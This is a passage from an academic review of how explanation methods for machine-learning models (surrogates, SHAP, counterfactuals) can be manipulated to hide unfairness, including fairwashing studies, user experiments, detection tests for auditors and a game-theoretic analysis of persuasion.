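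Computer security is a more natural setting for these changes because the attacker often supplies the input. An attacker whose malicious file cannot avoid detection could still benefit if the explanation points an analyst to a harmless part of the file. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) tested changes that alter the explanation but not the label, and found that LIME's explanations changed more than those of a classifier built to explain itself. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) describes how an attacker with only partial knowledge of an image or text model can make its explanations misleading through imperceptible changes to the input.

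A bank has less use for this method because an application form has few fields and the applicant would notice if the recorded income were wrong. A refused applicant controls the form but gains nothing from a false explanation of the refusal. A provider that works with images, sound or long documents has more room to make changes that nobody would notice, and it could limit those changes to inputs for which someone requests an explanation. An auditor who inspected the model would find nothing wrong, and would need the original input to detect the change.

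## Simple stand-in models that make an unfair model look fair

A provider can leave the model and the input unchanged and present a fairer-looking surrogate model as the explanation. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines its title term as giving people the false impression that a model "respects some ethical values". In the paper's main scenario, a group of people complain about a company's decisions and ask how it reached them. The company keeps its model secret and sends them a surrogate fitted to their cases.

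They measure unfairness by the gap between two groups in the rate of favourable decisions,

$$\text{unfairness} = \bigl|P(\hat y = 1 \mid s=1) - P(\hat y = 1 \mid s=0)\bigr|,$$

where $\hat y = 1$ is a favourable decision and $s$ is a sensitive feature such as gender. The company wants a surrogate with high fidelity and a smaller gap than its own model has.

### How 90% agreement can hide most of a gap

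Suppose a bank's model decides on 100 men and 100 women, and the bank fits a surrogate to the decisions:

| | Men approved | Women approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's model | 65 | 40 | 25 points |
| Surrogate | 55 | 50 | 5 points |

The surrogate predicts refusal for 10 men whom the bank approved and approval for 10 women whom the bank refused. It matches the other 180 decisions, so its fidelity is 90%, but its gap between men's and women's approval rates is only a fifth of the bank's.

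Even fewer errors are enough when one group is small. If $q$ is the smaller group's share of the applicants, a surrogate with fidelity $F$ can reduce the gap by up to

$$\frac{1-F}{q}.$$

In the table this is $0.1/0.5$, or 20 points. If only 40 of the 200 applicants were women and the approval rates were unchanged, 10 false approvals of women would close the whole 25-point gap, at a fidelity of 95%.

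This is only an upper limit, because the bank cannot choose the surrogate's errors one person at a time. A surrogate with a few rules treats many people alike, so the bank has to find simple rules whose errors make the model look fair.

### Searching for a flattering rule list

Aïvodji and colleagues automated that search for rule lists. A rule list is a chain of if-then rules, and the first rule that fits a person determines the prediction. Their algorithm, LaundryML, looks for the list that minimises

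$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{error} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda K,$$

where the error is the share of complainants for whom the list and the model disagree, $K$ is the number of rules, and $\lambda$ penalises long lists. With $\beta = 0$ this is an honest search for a short and accurate surrogate. Raising $\beta$ makes the search accept more errors in exchange for a smaller gap. Once the algorithm has found the best list, it bans one of the conditions in that list and searches again, and it repeats this to build a collection. Aïvodji and colleagues generated 50 lists per setting, from which a dishonest company could pick the most convenient.

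They tested the method on random forests, which combine many decision trees. One forest predicted whether people in a US census dataset (Adult Income) earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other predicted reoffending in COMPAS. Among the rule lists with at most half of the forest's gap, they chose the one with the highest fidelity:

| Dataset | Sensitive feature | Forest's gap | Surrogate's gap | Fidelity |
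|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | gender | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| COMPAS | race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

They also audited the forests and the surrogates with FairML, a tool that ranks features by their influence on a model's output. On Adult Income, gender fell from second place in the forest's ranking to last in the surrogate's, and on COMPAS, race fell from fifth to thirteenth.

The Adult Income result is fairly convincing. The COMPAS surrogate is wrong about one decision in four, so the complainants could reasonably object that it doesn't describe how the company treated them. Fidelity can also be misleadingly high when most of a model's decisions are the same. If a model refuses 90% of applicants, a surrogate that refuses everybody has a fidelity of 90% and no gap.

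Aïvodji and colleagues also considered complaints from individuals. For each woman or Black defendant with an unfavourable prediction and a gap of more than 0.05 among similar people, they looked for a rule list that gave that person the same prediction with a smaller gap among those similar people. With $\beta = 0.9$, they found a list with no gap for every such woman in Adult Income, and one with at most half of the model's gap for every such defendant in COMPAS. But each list only had to match the model's decision for that one person. A rule that refuses everyone in the group does so with no gap, so the result mostly shows how little a single complainant can check.

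### People and models the surrogate was not fitted to

A surrogate tailored to one group of complainants might fail for the next group. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, tested this on four datasets: Adult Income, COMPAS, a Portuguese bank's marketing calls and Taiwanese credit card defaults. They trained four types of complex model on each and fitted rule lists, decision trees and logistic regressions as surrogates. They set a limit on unfairness and looked for the surrogate with the highest fidelity below it, instead of weighting error against unfairness. They repeated this for 300 limits to trace the whole trade-off between fidelity and fairness.

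Logistic regressions with less than half of the model's unfairness had a fidelity above 92% on Adult Income, 96% on the marketing data, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on the credit card data. These figures held for four definitions of unfairness, some of which compare error rates between groups instead of rates of favourable decisions. Fidelity was only slightly lower than that of a surrogate with no limit on unfairness.

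The strength of the evidence varies across the four datasets. In the credit card data, the models' gap in favourable decisions was only 2 or 3 percentage points, so there was little unfairness to hide. COMPAS had the largest gaps, at 24 to 28 points, but the lowest fidelity. Adult Income is the most worrying case, because the surrogate halved a gap of 16 or 17 points while still matching more than nine in ten of the model's decisions.

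Aïvodji and colleagues then applied the surrogates to people whose data hadn't been used to fit them. Fidelity and unfairness were similar to before, and fidelity dropped considerably for only a fraction of the surrogates. An auditor who checked a surrogate on a held-back second group of complainants would therefore miss most of the manipulation. The company could also reuse the same surrogate to justify later decisions.

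Many surrogates fitted to one model also worked for others. On Adult Income, a logistic regression fitted to a neural network under a tight limit on unfairness matched 95% of the network's decisions and 93% to 95% of the decisions of three other types of model. This is probably because models trained on the same data agree about most people. In some combinations, however, no surrogate met the limit for the new model.

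### Hiding the feature instead of the gap

A provider may care more about whether race or gender appears in the explanation than about the gap. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can leave out a prohibited feature and still have perfect fidelity. In their example, two features always match, so a rule that uses only the permitted one reproduces every decision the model bases on the prohibited one.

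They also prove a version for features that are only correlated. Let $L$ be the share of cases on which two models disagree, $B$ the provider's model, $E$ its best simple explanation, and $E_+$ a simple explanation restricted to features that recipients find acceptable. Then

$$L(E_+, B) \le L(E, B) + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A.$$

The term $\epsilon_R$ is the share of decisions that change if the provider replaces its model with the best complex model that has acceptable features. The term $\epsilon_A$ is the extra error from applying the same restriction to a simple explanation of that replacement. If $L(E,B)$, $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_A$ are 1%, 1% and 0.5%, a misleading explanation exists with a fidelity of at least 96.5%. The bound on infidelity is small when the other features are enough to reconstruct race or gender.

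This kind of surrogate hides much less of the gap in outcomes. By the formula above, a surrogate with 98% fidelity can hide at most 8 percentage points of the gap if the smaller group makes up a quarter of the cases. A recipient who compares the surrogate's predictions by race would still see most of a large gap, but one who only reads its rules would not.

### Law students and a bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether such explanations mislead people. They recruited 47 law students, of whom 16 reported in-depth knowledge of bail decisions and 31 at least some familiarity. The students marked which of 37 features, taken from the records of about 32,000 defendants in US state courts, a bail model should use or leave out. Race and gender were the clearest choices to leave out, while previous time in jail and previous failure to appear in court were the most popular to include.

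The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, applying one set of rules to African American defendants and another to everyone else. For example, it classified African American men who did not pay rent as risky. It ignored both features the students wanted and was 83% accurate. Its rules were readable, so the researchers could show it directly to some students and find out whether they would reject it.

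They also made three surrogates with nearly equal fidelity. In those without race and gender, correlated features such as previous arrests, home ownership and having children could stand in for them. Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main test. Each saw either the model or one surrogate, and answered whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it:

| What the student saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
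|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and both preferred features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with both preferred features but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

All the students knew that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. They mostly explained their answers by whether race and gender appeared.

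If the 41 students were split evenly, each percentage describes about ten people. The 9.1% would be one student in eleven and the 70% seven in ten, while the 88% probably means that all but one trusted a model they should have rejected. A difference as large as that between 9.1% and 70% would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the study is good evidence that leaving out race and gender increased trust. The size of the effect is very uncertain, as is the paper's headline figure of a 9.8-fold increase, because the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0% to 41% for the 9.1% result and from 35% to 93% for the 70% result. The difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, so the study does not show that adding the preferred features increased trust further.

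The sample also cannot show how judges would react, or what anyone would do with real defendants and a chance to question the provider. The study used one model and one surrogate of each kind. The remaining six students could explore different explanations interactively, for instance by asking how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted the model. This is encouraging, but six people are too few to show that interaction solves the problem.

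### Larger studies of whether explanations mislead people

Two newer studies test related questions with more participants, though neither repeats the bail experiment. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 people recruited online to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a biased model. The explanations were honest and listed each feature's contribution. Some participants saw a model that used gender, and others saw one that used the applicant's university, which could reveal gender because some were women's colleges.

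Explanations that listed gender helped people notice the unfairness, but those that listed university did not. This supports the mechanism behind the bail result, since people seem to look for the sensitive feature by name and overlook its substitutes. Both kinds of explanation also led participants to predict repayment for fewer women, even when they had noticed that the model was unfair. These predictions were more accurate, because the researchers had constructed the data so that women repaid less often.

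Halfway through the study, Goyal and colleagues told participants that the model was biased, and told some of them which universities were associated with women. For the model that used university, giving participants both facts along with explanations made them more aware of the bias and led them to predict repayment for more women. Without explanations, the two facts raised awareness but did not make participants' predictions fairer. An honest explanation can therefore help if the recipient also knows which features stand in for gender, but a provider that is fairwashing has no reason to share that.

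Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, found that accurate information can mislead people too. Their model predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. Its 93.7% accuracy sounds impressive but is lower than the 94.8% achieved by predicting that everyone would pass. The 83 participants each judged eight candidates. Some saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had developed the model. Others also saw accuracy statistics, and a third group saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's features and the real exam results of similar candidates.

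Participants who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the rest. When the model was wrong, they followed it in 89% of cases, compared with 75%. Nobody worked out that the model used only race and gender. Participants with more information rated the model fairer on race, but their ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. Correll and colleagues did not test a surrogate, so their study is evidence that people trust detailed explanations too readily, but not that fairwashing with a surrogate works.

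### Comparing the surrogate's errors between groups

In the bank example, the surrogate refused some men the model approved and approved some women the model refused. In *Washing The Unwashable*, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) look for opposite errors like these. For each group $a$, let $T_a$ be the share of the model's approvals that the surrogate also approves, and $F_a$ the share of the model's refusals that the surrogate approves. In the example, $T$ is 85% for men and 100% for women, while $F$ is 0% for men and 17% for women.

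An honest surrogate makes errors as well, and these usually shrink the gap slightly. If $\mu_a$ is the model's approval rate for group $a$, the surrogate's rate is $\mu_a T_a + (1-\mu_a)F_a$. When $T$ and $F$ are the same for both groups, subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

$$\text{surrogate's gap} = (T - F)\times\text{model's gap}.$$

With $T = 0.95$ and $F = 0.05$, a 25-point gap in the model appears as a 22.5-point gap in the surrogate, so a somewhat smaller gap does not prove dishonesty. But a surrogate with the same error rates for both groups cannot hide the whole gap unless $T = F$, and then it no longer tracks the model's decisions within either group. To hide most of a gap at high fidelity, the provider needs a surrogate whose error rates differ between the groups.

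Shamsabadi and colleagues measure that difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

$$C_{KL} = \sum_{j} C_{0,j}\log\frac{C_{0,j}}{C_{1,j}}, \qquad C_a = (T_a,\ F_a,\ 1-F_a,\ 1-T_a).$$

The auditor flags the surrogate if the score exceeds a threshold. The auditor needs the surrogate, the complainants' data and the decisions they received, but not access to the model. In experiments on COMPAS, Adult Income and the marketing data, the score generally rose as the researchers forced the surrogate's gap down.

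Choosing the threshold is difficult because no single value would work for both COMPAS and the marketing data. On COMPAS, the average score was between 0.10 and 0.17 for slight fairwashing and between 0.16 and 0.26 for heavy fairwashing, depending on the models. On the marketing data, the ranges were almost identical (0.03 to 0.05 and 0.03 to 0.06), so even a threshold chosen for that dataset would separate slight from heavy fairwashing poorly.

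Shamsabadi and colleagues also considered a provider who knows about the test and looks for the surrogate with the smallest unfairness gap whose score stays under the threshold. For one COMPAS model with a gap of 0.214, a threshold of 0.2 allowed a high-fidelity surrogate with no gap. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 left a gap of at least 0.107, so the provider could still hide half of the unfairness. The stricter threshold would also cause many false alarms, because surrogates for this model with only slight fairwashing had an average score of about 0.10. The paper describes the test as robust to an informed provider, but these figures suggest it only limits fairwashing.

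An auditor with a representative set of decisions could compute the model's gap directly, without the surrogate. The score is more useful for judging whether the provider's explanation is honest. However, complainants are rarely representative because most of them have been refused, and a group with few approvals gives a poor estimate of $T_a$.

The test would also miss the surrogates from the bail study. A surrogate that replaces race with correlated features and matches every decision has $T = 1$ and $F = 0$ for both groups, so its score is zero.

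## Choosing a convenient explanation from many valid ones

A provider that alters its model, an input or a surrogate leaves something behind for an auditor to find. It can also leave all of them alone, compute several accurate explanations of one decision, and show the recipient the one that suits it best. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, list eight different counterfactual explanations for one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. Each comes from a different method or setting, and each gives changes that would have led the same model to approve the loan. Four of them show the range (the numbers are the dataset's own codes):

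| Method | Changes that lead to approval |
|---|---|
| SEDC | bank account from 0 to 1 |
| DiCE | other investments from 0 to 24 |
| CBR | bank account from 0 to 1, residence time from 22 to 0.25 |
| WIT | all 14 features, including sex |

A bank that feared a discrimination claim could avoid WIT and use one of the other seven explanations, which leave sex unchanged. None of the eight shows whether sex mattered, because WIT, the only one that changes sex, also changes everything else.

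Goethals and colleagues describe three ways a provider can exploit this variety: switching to another method, changing a method's settings, or rerunning a method that has a random component until it returns a convenient explanation. The variety extends beyond one applicant. In *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) generated over 192,000 explanations with 12 methods and two models on 40 datasets. They found that a provider with several counterfactuals to choose from could leave out an awkward feature and include a preferred one.

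### The argument from opposed interests

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this freedom makes such explanations unsuitable wherever the provider and the recipient want different things. The paper calls a context cooperative if everyone involved wants the most informative explanation, as when a company debugs its own model. Having many explanations is an advantage there. A context is adversarial if the parties' interests conflict. For example, an applicant who has been refused a loan may want to contest the refusal, while the bank benefits from an explanation that nobody can use against it.

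An explanation helps the applicant contest the decision only if it is correct. But according to Bordt and colleagues, a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals each summarise a different aspect of the function. Researchers can rule out methods whose results do not depend on the model, but they cannot show that any one of the remaining methods is the correct one. The applicant therefore has no grounds to object when the bank picks the method it prefers. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) had already warned that explanations which highlight a few features give decision makers unchecked power.

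Bordt and colleagues identify four things the provider controls: the explanation method, its parameters, the model's exact decision boundary, and the reference data.

The claim that no true reason exists is most convincing for complicated models. If a simple model approves every man and refuses every woman, gender is the reason for a refusal, and a method that hid this would be a bad one. Some of the ambiguity lies in the question. "Why did she score lower than the average applicant?" and "Why did she score lower than the average woman?" are different questions, and SHAP gives a definite answer to each. Much of the provider's power comes from choosing which question to answer, and in principle somebody else could make that choice.

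### How often methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues named the problem and measured how common it is. They interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One described a refused loan where a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one explanation and weighed against it according to another.

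Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on a version of COMPAS with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods tended to disagree more on datasets with more features. On news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position.

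These figures do not mean that most of the methods are wrong, because methods that measure different things can disagree. For example, the gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input should give different rankings when the inputs differ in size. Some methods also agree closely. The rankings from LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 on photographs divided into patches, although the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on single pixels was 0.001.

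In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on when the two conflicted. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. If specialists with no stake in the outcome have no principled way to choose, a bank can easily defend whichever explanation it chooses.

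### Choosing the comparison group

A provider can also change a SHAP explanation by choosing different background data. Bordt and colleagues show this with a simple dataset of two groups. For one person in the first group, SHAP attributes the prediction to one feature when the background data contain only that group, but almost entirely to the other feature when the data contain everyone.

The bank that gave gender a weight of 0.9, with men coded 1 and women −1, shows why. SHAP multiplies that weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the background average. A woman's gender therefore contributes $0.9 \times (-1 - 0) = -0.9$ if the background has equal numbers of men and women, but $0.9 \times (-1 - (-1)) = 0$ if it contains only women.

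An auditor would notice that the bank had left out all the men. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) studies a subtler version. An auditor knows the model's outputs for everyone and has found that women get lower scores than men. The company replies that the gap comes from legitimate features that differ between the groups. To check, the auditor computes SHAP values for women with men as the background and averages them over all pairs of a woman and a man. The averages add up to the gap, so they show how much of it comes from gender itself. For privacy reasons, the company gives the auditor only a sample of the records, and the company chooses the sample.

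Suppose the model approves everyone with a high income, but only men among those with a low income. A woman with a low income is refused. Her SHAP values depend on which man she is compared with:

| Man used for comparison | His decision | Gender | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | approved | −1 | 0 |
| High income | approved | −0.5 | −0.5 |

If half of the men have low incomes, a representative sample gives gender an average contribution of −0.75, while a sample of only high-income men gives −0.5. The model approves all the men, so an auditor who compares its outputs for the sample with its outputs for all men sees no difference. The trick depends on gender mattering more for some people than for others. In a linear model, gender would contribute the same amount whichever man the company picked.

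Laberge and colleagues automate the selection. If $\phi_s(z_j)$ is the sensitive feature's average attribution, here a negative number, when man $j$ is the comparison, the company gives each man a probability $\omega_j$ of entering the sample by solving

$$\min_{\omega}\; -\sum_j \omega_j\,\phi_s(z_j) \;+\; \lambda\, W(\omega),$$

where $W$ measures how far the outputs in the reweighted group are from those of all men. A larger $\lambda$ makes the sample harder to detect. The company also runs the auditor's statistical tests itself and keeps only weights that rarely trigger them.

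In 46 attacks with samples of 200 records from each group, the median reduction in the sensitive feature's attribution was about 90% on COMPAS and on a bank's marketing data, and about 50% on Adult Income and Communities and Crime. In one example from Adult Income, gender went from having the most negative attribution to having the sixth most negative. The auditor's tests consistently failed to detect the selection. Redrawing random samples for the same length of time and keeping the best one reduced the attribution much less.

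This is strong evidence against letting the company choose the sample. A fairly simple remedy is for the auditor to draw record numbers at random and request the data for those 200 people, which would reveal no more data than the company already agreed to share. To mislead the auditor, the company would then have to falsify records, which is a different and riskier kind of deception.

### Grouping ages and races

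The way a provider encodes a feature also affects its attribution. Suppose a linear score rises by 0.02 for each year of age and the average applicant is 45. For a 30-year-old, age contributes $0.02 \times (30 - 45) = -0.30$. If the bank replaces every age under 50 with that group's median of 40, age contributes only $0.02 \times (40 - 45) = -0.10$, provided the overall average stays at 45.

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, found the same effect in US census data. For one person the model predicted to have a low income, age was the most important feature, with a weight of 0.99. When the researchers divided age into 12 equal ranges for the explanation, without changing the model, age's weight fell to 0.37 and it dropped to fifth place. They also searched for the age ranges that would push age furthest down the ranking.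 In a model that predicted public health insurance, merging the White and Black categories was enough to bring the importance of race close to zero.

Their most striking figure, a shift of up to 20 places in the ranking of age, comes from a separate experiment in which they retrained the model on the grouped data, so part of that shift may reflect a real change in what the model used.

Grouping a feature's values can make an explanation unfaithful. Hwang and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if its attributions still add up to the model's original decision. With only two age groups, this held for 89% of people in the income data, so about one explanation in nine added up to the wrong decision. An applicant who received one of these could detect the error by summing the attributions. For race, at least 98% of explanations were faithful, so this check would reveal very little. An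 auditor would do better to ask how the provider encoded each feature and to recompute the explanation with the original values.

### A definition of cherry-picking

Choosing among explanations is unavoidable, so the difficulty is to say when a choice is improper. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, propose a definition. Let $\mathcal F$ be the models under consideration, $\mathcal A$ the explanation methods, and $A_f(x)$ the counterfactual that method $A$ finds for applicant $x$ and model $f$. The possible explanations are

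$$\mathcal E(x) = \{A_f(x) : f \in \mathcal F,\ A \in \mathcal A\}.$$

A method with a random component counts as a separate method for each random seed (the number that fixes its random choices). The provider also has a utility function $u(x,e)$, which scores each explanation $e$, and a tie-breaking rule. An explanation is cherry-picked if it is not ranked first.

Hinns and colleagues illustrate this with a woman who was refused a loan and five changes to her application, each of which would get her the loan. One possible utility favours explanations that change the fewest features, with ties broken by order in the list. Another favours explanations closest to her real application.

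| | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Rank | Distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | €25,000 | F | temporary | 30 | | | | |
| $e_1$ | €28,000 | M | temporary | 30 | 2 | 1 | 1.044 | 2 |
| $e_2$ | €30,000 | F | permanent | 35 | 3 | 2 | 1.500 | 4 |
| $e_3$ | €26,000 | F | permanent | 31 | 3 | 3 | 1.025 | 1 |
| $e_4$ | €35,000 | M | temporary | 32 | 3 | 4 | 1.470 | 3 |
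| $e_5$ | €30,000 | M | permanent | 35 | 4 | 5 | 1.803 | 5 |

If the bank has committed to showing the explanation with the fewest changes, it must show $e_1$, which reveals that being a man would have helped. Showing $e_3$ instead would be cherry-picking. But the bank can look at all five explanations first and then announce that it uses distance. Hinns and colleagues compute distance by scaling income and age to run from 0 to 1 and counting a change of gender or job as 1. This gives $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.044$ for $e_1$ and $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 1^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 1.025$ for $e_3$, so $e_3$ ranks first and gender disappears from the explanation. Because distance is a standard criterion, nothing in the announcement looks wrong. Hinns and colleagues call this concealment "omittance".

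The definition counts a choice of explanation as cherry-picking only if it departs from the provider's real criterion. A bank that had decided from the start never to show a change of gender would not be cherry-picking, because its utility would rank such explanations last. It might have a good reason, since a woman it refused can do little with the information that it would have accepted a man. The rule can make explanations more useful to applicants, but it can also hide discrimination from an auditor.

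### Tests at three levels of access

Hinns and colleagues examined how much an auditor could detect with different amounts of information. They used the Adult Income dataset, a random forest and a version of DiCE that searches at random. This version replaces one feature with a value from another person in the data, then two features, and so on until the decision changes. The dishonest provider avoided any explanation that changed sex, marital status or relationship.

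With full access, the auditor has the model, the code, the seeds and the stated utility, and can recompute every explanation. The provider ran DiCE with ten seeds, which gave up to ten explanations per person. When the provider claimed to choose the explanation with the shortest distance, the auditor could see that some of its choices were not the best available. When it claimed to choose the one with the fewest changes, the auditor found no discrepancy in the first 10 cases, because explanations with and without the avoided features often tied. In 8 of the first 100 cases, the provider had passed over a better explanation.

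The auditor therefore needs a large enough sample. If 8% of cases reveal the selection, a random sample of 10 will miss all of them 43% of the time, and the auditor needs 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Even then, the auditor relies on the provider to disclose all ten seeds. A provider that tried a thousand seeds and declared only the convenient ones would pass, because rerunning the declared procedure would reproduce its explanations exactly.

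An auditor with partial access who sees a single run and does not know the seed cannot reliably tell from the average quality of the explanations whether the provider restricted the search. Hinns and colleagues varied the seed of the model 50 times and the seed of DiCE 50 times, and ran each version with and without the ban on the three features. This gave 100 pairs of runs, each averaged over 500 people. In 25 of the pairs, the restricted search produced better explanations, changing fewer features on average than the unrestricted one, even though the ban removes options. This can happen because DiCE stops at the first solution it finds, so a narrower search may find a better one by chance.

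Besides average quality, an auditor could check which features the explanations change. If none of 500 explanations changed sex, marital status or relationship, that pattern would suggest a restriction, but it would not show whether the provider wanted to give practical advice or to hide something.

The auditor can show almost nothing from the explanations alone. Hinns and colleagues prove that if any model, method and utility are allowed, every explanation is possible and some utility would rank it first. The auditor can show more if the provider claims to use a simple model, such as a linear score. Suppose applicants pool their explanations and find that men were told they needed an income above €50,000, while women were told they needed one below it. No linear score can produce both explanations, because a higher income must either raise the score for everyone or lower it for everyone.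 The provider must have misstated its model or its method.

### Fixing the method in advance

These results suggest settling the choices before anyone sees the explanations. Hinns and colleagues recommend that providers disclose every setting, seed and computing limit, that a policy determine the seeds, and that industries such as banking agree on shared standards. A standard for credit refusals could prescribe SHAP with a particular treatment of missing features, background data drawn by the auditor, and ages in whole years. A bank could then no longer choose among methods, rerun them or pick the comparison group to get a convenient explanation.

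Giving recipients more explanations is a weaker remedy. Wachter and colleagues suggested that several diverse counterfactuals may often help more than the single closest one. But Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in the German Credit dataset, which has only 20 features. A bank that shows five of them still chooses which five, unless the standard also specifies how to select them.

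A fixed method may suit an applicant who wants to know what to change but not one who suspects discrimination, and a dishonest provider who knows the method can design around it. Still, fixing the method addresses three of the four sources of discretion that Bordt and colleagues list, all except the model.

### Discretion over the model

Several models can usually perform the same task about equally well, and a provider can choose among them based on their explanations. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on a dataset of diabetes patients, with test accuracies of 71% and 74%. The two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when both made the same prediction for a patient.

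Counterfactuals depend on the model too. On the German Credit dataset, a boosted tree model was 76% accurate and a logistic regression 74%. For a typical person who got the same decision from both, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the boosted trees also worked for the logistic regression. On a breast cancer dataset, a linear regression had many counterfactuals that changed only one feature, while a random forest with a similarly low error had none.

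Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *X-Hacking*, tested how easily someone could exploit this deliberately. The name refers to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report only those with a significant result. They used SHAP for every explanation, so the experiment tests whether fixing the explanation method is enough to prevent this. For each of 23 datasets, they trained a random forest with standard settings and noted which feature SHAP ranked highest. They then searched automatically through other model types, settings and ways of preparing the data. They counted a model as defensible if it was at least as accurate as the random forest, and the search succeeded if it found a defensible model for which SHAP no longer ranked that feature in the top three.

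The search succeeded on 15 of the 23 datasets within an hour. On 14 of them it took less than six minutes, and on one dataset only three seconds. But when Sharma and colleagues targeted each of the four most important features in every dataset, they found no defensible model for 20 of the 92 features in 12 hours. The search can succeed only if other features carry much of the same information as the targeted one, because otherwise the model loses accuracy when it relies less on that feature. In simulations, the researchers could reverse the apparent effect of a redundant feature but not of one that carried unique information.

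The result shows that an explanation can change even when the explanation method stays the same, but it is weaker than it may appear. A random forest with standard settings is easy to match, so the standard for a "defensible" model is low. Two models that are each 75% accurate could also disagree on as many as half of all cases, and Sharma and colleagues do not report how many decisions changed. The new explanation may also be correct, because SHAP should give gender a low attribution if the new model uses title instead. That low attribution would not show that the bank treats men and women alike.

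Comparing several explanation methods would not necessarily reveal that a provider had chosen a convenient explanation. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the level of disagreement between methods as something developers can control when they train a model. Methods can therefore agree partly because of how the provider trained the model, not only because the reasons for a decision are clear.

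Sharma and colleagues suggest that an auditor with the data could train many plausible models and plot how important each one makes the feature in question. A reported value at the extreme end of that range would be suspicious. They also suggest registering the whole analysis in advance, including how the provider will select its model. This would help if the provider had not yet seen the explanations, but the provider could privately search for a model with a convenient explanation and register it afterwards. Bordt and colleagues point out that an outside examiner can hardly call a model inappropriate if it performs well on the provider's data.

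They conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates or error rates between groups. The tests may resemble existing explanation methods, but the examiner designs them and can run them whichever explanation the provider prefers. This is good advice for an auditor, but a refused applicant who has only one letter from the bank can't run such tests.

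## Explanations designed by a party with its own interests

Economists have studied what a listener can learn from a speaker who wants a particular response. Their work applies well to explanations, because a provider usually wants the recipient to approve a model, accept a refusal or change some behaviour. What the recipient learns depends mainly on whether the provider can lie and whether it can commit in advance to a rule for what it will report.

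Suppose a company asks a regulator to approve a model. The company knows whether the model is fair, and wants approval either way. The regulator knows only that 30% of such models are fair, and approves a model if it is at least 50% likely to be fair.

### Talk, proof and silence

The company's claims are useless to the regulator if it cannot check them. Economists call such claims cheap talk. A company would call its model fair whether or not it was, so the regulator keeps its estimate at 0.3 and approves nothing.

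The result changes if the company can stay silent but cannot lie, for instance because the regulator can verify any evidence the company submits. Companies with fair models then prove it, so the regulator can infer that a silent company's model is unfair. The argument also works for degrees of unfairness. Suppose the gap between men's and women's approval rates is equally likely to be 0, 10, 20 or 30 percentage points, and the regulator at first assumes that a silent company has the average gap of 15. Companies with gaps of 0 and 10 gain by disclosing them. The average among silent companies then rises to 25, so those with a gap of 20 disclose too, and the regulator can infer that any company still silent has a gap of 30.

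This unravelling happens only if the recipient knows that the provider has the evidence and could reveal it at no cost. A refused applicant rarely knows this. A bank may show a counterfactual that leaves gender unchanged, but the applicant does not know which other counterfactuals the bank computed and left out.

### Persuading a regulator who reasons correctly

In the third case, the company commits to a reporting rule before it knows the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out the best rule for a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict, and their numbers carry over to the regulator. The company reports "fair" for every fair model and for 3 in 7 of the unfair ones. When the regulator receives that report, the probability that the model is fair is

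$$\frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \frac{3}{7}} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5,$$

which is just enough for approval. The company gets this report 60% of the time, so its chance of approval rises from 0 to 0.6. The regulator knows the rule, knows why the company chose it and makes no mistake in its reasoning.

For 100 models, of which 30 are fair, the three cases compare as follows:

| | Fair models approved | Unfair models approved | Correct decisions |
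|---|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable talk | 0 | 0 | 70 |
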